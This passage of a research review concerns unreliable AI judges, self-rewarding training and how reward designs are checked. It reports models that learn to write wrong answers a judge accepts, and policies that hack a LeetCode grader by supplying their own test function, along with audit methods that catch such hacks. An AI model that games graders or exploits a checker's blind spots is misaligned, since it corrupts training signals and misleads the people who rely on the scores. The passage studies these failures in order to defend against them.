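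The model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each school mathematics question and judged them without a reference answer. It then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou made it answer in a short format without reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. Zhou used the reference answers only to measure the results.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
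|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that are correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 65.1% | 90.6% |

Even before training, wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 51.5% of all answers (0.791 × 0.651) and about 72% of those it accepted, so training mostly reinforced mistakes. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's acceptance rate tracked it.

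The gap between the acceptance rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. At 20.9% accuracy the limit is 79.1 points, and the observed gap was 73.5. When the models could reason at length, they were right 76% to 88% of the time and the gap was 9 to 13 points. This may be why other researchers see benefits from self-rewarding training. The outcome also varies between runs. With a Gemma model, the acceptance rate became inflated in three of five.

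Zhou then gave the trained model's wrong answers to the original, untrained judge. It accepted 89% of them, compared with 65% before, so the answers had become more convincing. This doesn't show that training on wrong answers also made the model a worse judge, so that last step of an inherited error is still an inference.

Adding other judges didn't solve the problem. Llama and Gemma judges also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, and 55% of the wrong answers passed even when all three families had to agree. Training against the three judges together made things worse, because the policy learned to satisfy all of them. A larger Qwen judge that had played no part in training also accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

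Selection can cause the same inflation without training. On programming problems, Zhou had a judge pick its favourite among 16 programs. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true success rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the share of picked programs that were correct rose only from 27% to 29%.

Reducing false accepts therefore matters whenever a judge chooses which attempts to keep. Suppose a judge accepts three correct attempts and seven wrong ones, and a program picks one of the ten at random. The program has a 30% chance of picking a correct attempt, which rises to 60% if the judge accepts only two of the wrong ones. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), refining a judge's instructions cut its false accepts from 105 to 71, and the chosen attempts succeeded more often.

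### Committing to an answer first

Telling the judge to recompute the answer before deciding helped little, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%. It could solve 93% of these problems, but seeing a finished answer had biased its verdicts.

In the strictest version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the answer under review. Zhou used these verdicts as the reward and found that the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method prevented inflated rewards, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

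Committing first works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming problems, it reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) makes the same argument about judges in self-improving agents.

A reward critic could likewise write down what the reward should do before reading the code. SpecGuard similarly keeps the tests away from the agent that writes the specification. But if the critic misunderstands the task, its description will be wrong too.

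### A biased judge can disable a safeguard

Some agents improve by writing reusable instructions, called skills, and retiring the ones that don't work. *The Blind Curator* (2026) tested whether retirement still works when the judge makes mistakes. The researchers added errors to a reliable score, mainly in a report-writing task. Retirement still worked when the errors went in both directions. But when enough failures passed as successes, the agent stopped retiring bad skills, and more data didn't help.

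A simple example shows why. Suppose the agent retires any skill that succeeds less than half the time, and a bad skill really succeeds 30% of the time. If the judge passes a share f of the failures, the measured success rate is

0.3 + 0.7f.

Once f exceeds about 29%, the measured rate is above 50% and the skill stays. Running more trials only gives a more precise estimate of the inflated rate. If the judge instead reverses a share e of all verdicts, the measured rate is 0.3 + 0.4e, which stays below 50% unless the judge is wrong at least half the time.

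The agent's overall results often stayed steady after skill retirement had stopped, so an operator who watched only the overall score could easily miss the problem. Results got worse only when the same errors also reduced the supply of useful new skills. *Library Drift*, by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, explains why retirement matters. As unmanaged skills pile up, the agent has more trouble finding the right one, and its performance stops improving.

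*The Blind Curator* suggests planting known defects before deployment and counting how many the judge passes. This takes little work and shows whether the false-pass rate is high enough to disable retirement.

### A simple model of repeated review

A small calculation shows how missed flaws, needless rewrites and false repairs combine. Suppose the same critic reviews a large collection of rewards in every round. Let

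- q be the share of rewards that are flawed;
- d the chance that the critic detects a flaw;
- r the chance that a repair of a detected flaw works;
- a the chance of a false alarm on a sound reward;
- b the chance that a needless rewrite breaks it.

After one round, the flawed share is

q′ = q(1 − dr) + (1 − q)ab.

The first term counts flawed rewards that stay flawed, and the second counts sound ones that a rewrite breaks. The share stops changing when repairs and breakages balance, which happens at

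q = ab / (ab + dr).

In this illustration, d = 0.6 and a = 0.023 are close to the ordinary judge's results in the SpecGuard study, and r = 0.14 comes from Rajan's one confirmed repair in seven. The value b = 0.3 is a guess. These values give ab = 0.0069 and dr = 0.084, so the flawed share settles near 7.6%. The numbers come from different experiments, so this is not a forecast for any real system.

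A collection that starts with 20% flawed rewards improves slowly and still has 12.4% after ten rounds. One that starts at 2% gets worse, reaching 2.5% after one round, because the critic breaks more rewards than it fixes. With better repairs (r = 0.9, about the rate at which Rajan obtained working tests by running them), the flawed share falls from 20% to 3% in three rounds and settles near 1.3%.

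The model assumes that a failed repair comes back for review. If a "repaired" label instead removes the reward from the queue, each detected flaw gets only one attempt. At r = 0.14, at most 14% of the original flaws get fixed, so a flawed share of 20% can't fall below 17.2%.

The model is also optimistic because it gives every flaw an independent 60% chance of detection in each round, so a flaw would escape five reviews only 1% of the time. In practice, the same critic tends to miss the same flaws. Suppose instead that the critic always detects 60% of flaws and never detects the other 40%, and that flaws introduced by rewrites split in the same proportions.

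| Rounds of review | Flawed, with a fresh chance each round | Flawed, with the same flaws always missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| 10 | 12.4% | 14.9% |
| 20 | 9.4% | 15.6% |

Both versions give the same result after one round, so a single test of the critic can't distinguish them. In the second version, 8% of the rewards have flaws that the critic never detects, however good its repairs are. Needless rewrites keep adding such flaws, and after about 12 rounds the total starts to rise. The rise would be smaller if the critic kept raising false alarms about the same few rewards, but the 8% would remain.

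*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* points out that any audit leaves errors unmeasured if they look plausible to every available reader. It recommends reviewers with different weaknesses, including people, and checks that need no judgement, such as calculations anyone can rerun. Running more rounds with the same critic adds no new reviewer and no check of that kind.

### Audits by a stronger grader during training

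Developers often have a reliable grader that costs too much to run on every attempt. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how to use such a grader on only some attempts. In their main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each LeetCode problem. A program could fool the ordinary grader by supplying its own test function. The stronger grader ran the real tests.

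The method first audits the groups with the fewest passing attempts, because catching a hack there prevents more harm. Training compares each attempt with the others in its group, so it reinforces a passing hack more strongly when fewer attempts pass. In a group of 16, training reinforces an undetected hack with a weight of about 3.75 if it is the only attempt that passes, 0.97 if eight pass and 0.25 if 15 pass.

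The second part penalizes caught hacks. In this environment, a pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure earned 0.5. Suppose a group has four hacks and 12 failures.

| Reward for each caught hack | Hack compared with the group average | Failure compared with the group average |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (penalty) | −2.25 | +0.75 |

Treating the hacks as ordinary failures removes the push towards hacking but teaches the policy nothing. The penalty reverses the push exactly.

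Training started from a policy that hacked in about 24% of attempts. The researchers trained for 40 steps, allowed audits of a third of the passing attempts, and applied the same penalty in every audited run.

| Audits | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Random single attempts | 46% to 56% |
| Random groups | 36% to 52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Near zero |

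The successful method also used about half as many audits as the random methods, because there were fewer passing attempts to check once hacking fell. Auditing 20% of passing attempts still worked, but at 10%, hacking stayed at 40% to 45%. In a second environment, the method used 28% as many audits as checking every passing attempt would, and its accuracy was within about two points.

These audits limit the damage from a missed flaw and keep many wrong answers out of the next model's training. They require a stronger grader and extra grading throughout training. Li and colleagues assumed their stronger grader was reliable, and they warn that a policy would learn to exploit its blind spots. They also tested only small models and short runs, in two environments where the stronger grader took few resources to run.

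### Comparing a reward with a human ranking

People can also check a reward without training a policy. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, have an expert rank several examples of behaviour, then calculate how the reward would rank them. Their measure of agreement, the trajectory alignment coefficient, is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

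P is the number of pairs that the expert's ranking and the reward's ranking put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the expert's. A score of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means the orders are reversed.

In the paper's example, a reward gives 10 for safe driving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, which is more than the reward for staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The reward agrees with the person on the other five of the six pairs of these four options, so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

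The measure can also reveal that a repair has failed. In the walking example from the first section, after the step bonus was halved, an agent that wandered before reaching the goal still earned more (2.0) than one that took the direct route (1.2) or one that circled (1.0). A person would rank the direct route first, wandering second and circling last. The reward gets two pairs right and one wrong, for a score of 0.33. Without the wandering agent in the ranking, the score would be a perfect 1, so the expert's examples have to include the behaviour that the flaw rewards.

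Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for a small grid world. The practitioners picked the reward that trained the better agent 93% of the time when they saw the scores and 65% when they saw only the rewards. Twelve ranked examples gave nearly the same results as 1,200, but only in this one simple environment. The task's true measure of success stood in for an expert in ranking the examples, and the researchers didn't count the time an expert would need.

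In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a harder task, landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents landed on the pad 63% of the time with rewards from people who saw the score and 20% of the time with rewards from those who didn't. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only five or six people. People who saw the score still changed the weights 44 times on average.

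A developer could calculate the score after each rewrite and keep the old version if the score fell. This would catch some needless rewrites and false repairs, although neither study tested the score with a language model critic. Most of the work is in getting the expert's ranking, which the developer can reuse for every later version. The score doesn't measure whether a reward is easy to learn from. Under the paper's assumptions, potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged, whether the shaping speeds up learning or slows it down.

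Outside labels can also improve the judge. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) fitted a judge's rubric to such labels and nearly halved the share of failures that the judge marked as passes. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) evolved a scoring method to match ten reference examples and audited it on a held-out set.

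### Preferences without running the environment

In medicine or traffic control, collecting examples of bad behaviour may be too dangerous or expensive. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, replace them with imagined outcomes. Their system, EARS, works as follows:

1. One language model plays a person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. They agree on a short list of things to measure, such as hospital capacity and the strictness of a lockdown, and write code for each.
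2. A program makes up pairs of outcomes by choosing values for these measurements. The two outcomes in a pair differ in at most two of them.
3. A person or model says which outcome is better. The program picks pairs that the answers so far leave most uncertain.
4. The program finds weights for the measurements that fit the answers.

The researchers tested EARS on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two known target rewards for each. In one version, a language model read a realistic description of the goals and supplied the preferences. This usually worked better than having a model write the reward directly from the same description. On one insulin target, the EARS reward had an alignment coefficient of 0.85, compared with 0.27 for the direct method. On one traffic target, however, EARS scored about zero, while the direct method scored 0.27.

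EARS reduces the risk of a missed flaw before training starts, because the reward must fit many specific choices instead of one critic's general approval. It needs no environment runs, but the tests with preferences from the target reward used 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons. None of the preferences in these experiments came from people, so it is unclear how well people would judge imagined outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible.

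If a language model supplies the preferences, the check isn't really independent, because the model may misread the goals both when it chooses the measurements and when it compares outcomes. Human preferences could correct badly chosen weights, but if the models leave an important measurement off the list, the comparisons won't cover it.
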